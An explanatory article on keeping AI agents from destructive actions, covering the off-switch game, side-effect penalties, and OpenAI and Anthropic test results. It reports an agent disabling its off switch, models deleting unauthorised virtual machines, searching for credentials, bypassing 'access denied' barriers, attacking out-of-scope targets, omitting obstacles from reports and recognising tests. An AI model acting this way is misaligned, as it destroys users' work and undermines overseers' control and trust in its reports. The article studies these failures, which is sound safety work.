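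A person may also refuse good deletions. Suppose the danger is 0.01 and the person stops every bad deletion but also refuses three in ten good ones. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 9.9, or about 6.9, while deleting without asking is worth 7.9, so an agent that trusted its own estimate would bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the same reasoning is dangerous if the agent is wrong about the risk.

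They also derive a formula for the trade-off. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × P

Here r is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and the second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the person's choices follow the action's value closely.

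In this model, the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. For a database agent, looking up the volume before asking is usually easy and harmless, and may make the question unnecessary. The lookup is riskier if the agent needs somebody else's login to do it.

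### Penalising side effects

A developer can also penalise an agent for reducing what it could do later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. Besides its real task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. For each action, it estimates how well it could achieve those goals after taking the action and how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. The larger the differences, the larger the penalty:

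penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ scale

In these formulas, s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the reward for the real task. Qᵢ is the total future reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i, with later rewards counting for less. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

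Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for clearing a login error, and deleting a volume would clear it. The volume holds a company's live database. The agent has three auxiliary goals, with invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after deleting the volume | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customers' bookings | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Produce sales reports | 8 | 0 | 8 |
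| Store new files | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The penalty for deleting the volume is 19 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the researchers' tests, the adjusted reward for deletion is 1 − 0.67 × 19/20, or about 0.36. Requesting a new login takes longer, so suppose it earns only 0.9 and has a penalty of 1. Its adjusted reward is about 0.87, so the agent requests the login. Two of the auxiliary goals need the database, although none of them involves deletion.

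The auxiliary goals can even be random. Turner and colleagues tested agents in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a square without side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Five random goals were enough to make the agent cautious. Many goals depend on the same things, so protecting a few goals tends to protect others, including ones the designer forgot.

### Where the penalty goes wrong

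The penalty also applies to deletions that somebody wants. If a customer closes an account and asks for its volume to be erased, the agent loses the same abilities as if it had deleted the volume by mistake. With λ at 0.67, the agent in the example would erase the volume, because 0.36 is better than the 0 it gets for doing nothing. But it would also delete a live volume to clear a login error if it had no less destructive way to do so. With λ at 1.5, the adjusted reward is about −0.43, so it would delete neither volume. No value of λ would make the agent carry out the requested deletion but not the harmful one, because the formula doesn't account for which losses people want.

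In the researchers' own tests, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching it ended the test and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing was greater than the reward.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ while the agent works, so designers would not have to guess it. The method mathematically guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Some can still occur, which is more acceptable when the agent might spoil a draft than when it might destroy the only copy of a database.

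The choice of baseline, the state with which the agent compares the results of its actions, causes further problems. Using the starting state as the baseline penalises ordinary changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands or the arrival of new orders. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect its reward and then dispose of the vase to bring the world back to that baseline. Similarly, a database agent could save a backup from a faulty clean-up program and later delete it.

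Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but the comparison can miss delayed effects. In one test, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step seemed to change little, because the agent could still disable it at the second. With the usual settings, the penalty was 1 instead of 250, and the simpler version of the agent disabled the switch.

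A deletion with a 48-hour delay could escape the penalty in the same way, since the agent could still cancel it just after requesting it. Simulating several steps ahead before comparing the results fixes this. The tests used nine steps, but for the deletion the simulation would have to run past the 48 hours.

Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under this baseline, even when it causes harm. If an agent blocks a shop's new orders to make a repair and then stops acting, it receives no penalty for leaving the block in place, although the shop is losing business. A car that waits in a junction would receive no penalty either. The method would therefore need a separate penalty for harmful inaction.

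Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises an agent only for reducing the range of situations it can still reach. Deleting the only copy of a database would incur a penalty because the agent could never reach a situation in which the data exists. But the agent could avoid a shutdown without penalty, since staying on increases what it can reach. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise increases as well as reductions, but this also penalises harmless improvements, such as the extra storage space in the example.

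The grid worlds were small enough for an agent to learn these values by trial and error. A coding agent deals with so many files, services and commands that the same calculation is impractical. AI companies have mostly reported a narrower approach, choosing particular kinds of damage and training models to avoid them.

### OpenAI's training and tests

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user made during a task. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for a coding model, OpenAI responded by training the model with a simulated user who made edits that conflicted with the model's work. The model earned a reward if it did not undo those edits. This resembles a side-effect penalty that protects only the user's edits.

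OpenAI also introduced a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A score of 1 is best.

| Model | Score | Date of the system card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | April 2026 |
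| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, tested again | 0.88 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |

Training may not account for all of the rise to 0.90. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions added instructions to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tested and released earlier models with extra prompts for caution. It trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that the model could work more independently, and the score fell slightly.

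Avoidance is also an incomplete measure, because an agent that does nothing never overwrites anything. The July card therefore adds a score for completing a difficult task correctly without overwriting protected data. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44, about half their scores for avoidance alone.

Learning to leave users' edits alone did not teach the models to undo their own safely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a harder test in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the main test but only 0.01 for perfect reversion on this one. OpenAI trained later models on this kind of task, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.52. Its score for preserving the user's work was 0.57, so asking it to undo all its changes still put that work at risk.

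OpenAI separately tests whether models ask for confirmation when a policy requires it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for important messages and 0.93 for other actions. OpenAI has also built a test for the opposite fault, in which an agent avoids work by asking permission for a task that is already clear.

OpenAI found that, despite these scores, GPT-5.6 Sol took "severity 3" actions in ordinary work more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate was still low. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one internal case, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, ended their running processes and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been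 lost.

OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort. This fits the meltdown experiments, where some unsafe behaviour became more common as reasoning effort increased.

Users made similar reports after the model's release in July 2026. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a user who lost nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up and a developer who lost a live database to "destructive integration tests". According to Vaughan, all the reported deletions happened with full access and no sandbox. 0dev reports that OpenAI responded with stricter checks on risky deletions and more safety training.

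### Results from late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows a large improvement in simulated office work. The tasks had vague instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction that tells the agent when to get the user's approval.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
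|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The written policy limited destructive actions by the older model as well as training alone did for the newer model. Neither result rules out rare failures. The policy did not reduce service disruption, although the rates are too low to say much about the difference.

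OpenAI also had both models redo the final step of 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At Astra's rate, a company running 1,000 such tasks a day would still see about two flags of that severity every three days. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that preceded the PocketOS deletion.

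In a separate test, models met barriers such as "access denied" errors. Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised more tests. In the coding simulation, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol.

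The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found worse behaviour in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task. It requested the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. Asking permission only helps if the agent waits for a real answer. A clear ban on internet access reduced the out-of-scope behaviour from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

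Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report based on the news agency AFP, adds that AISI later found that Astra strayed from safety rules more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. This contradicts the ranking in OpenAI's own tests, so the improvement may not extend to every kind of task. The report also quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that another version, Astra 6.1, did not meet the company's standard for staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI cancelled that version's release.

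OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.

Anthropic uses similar methods. It tested Claude Mythos Preview for destructive behaviour in a simulated system and by resampling Claude Code sessions. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In September, after assessing recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also found that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly.

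Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that the model was aware that such actions were transgressive as it took them. This failure differs from the one in the off-switch game. Better estimates of danger would help an agent that wrongly believes a volume is unused, but they would not stop one that already represents a deletion as forbidden and proceeds anyway, unless its training also made permission matter more than finishing the task.
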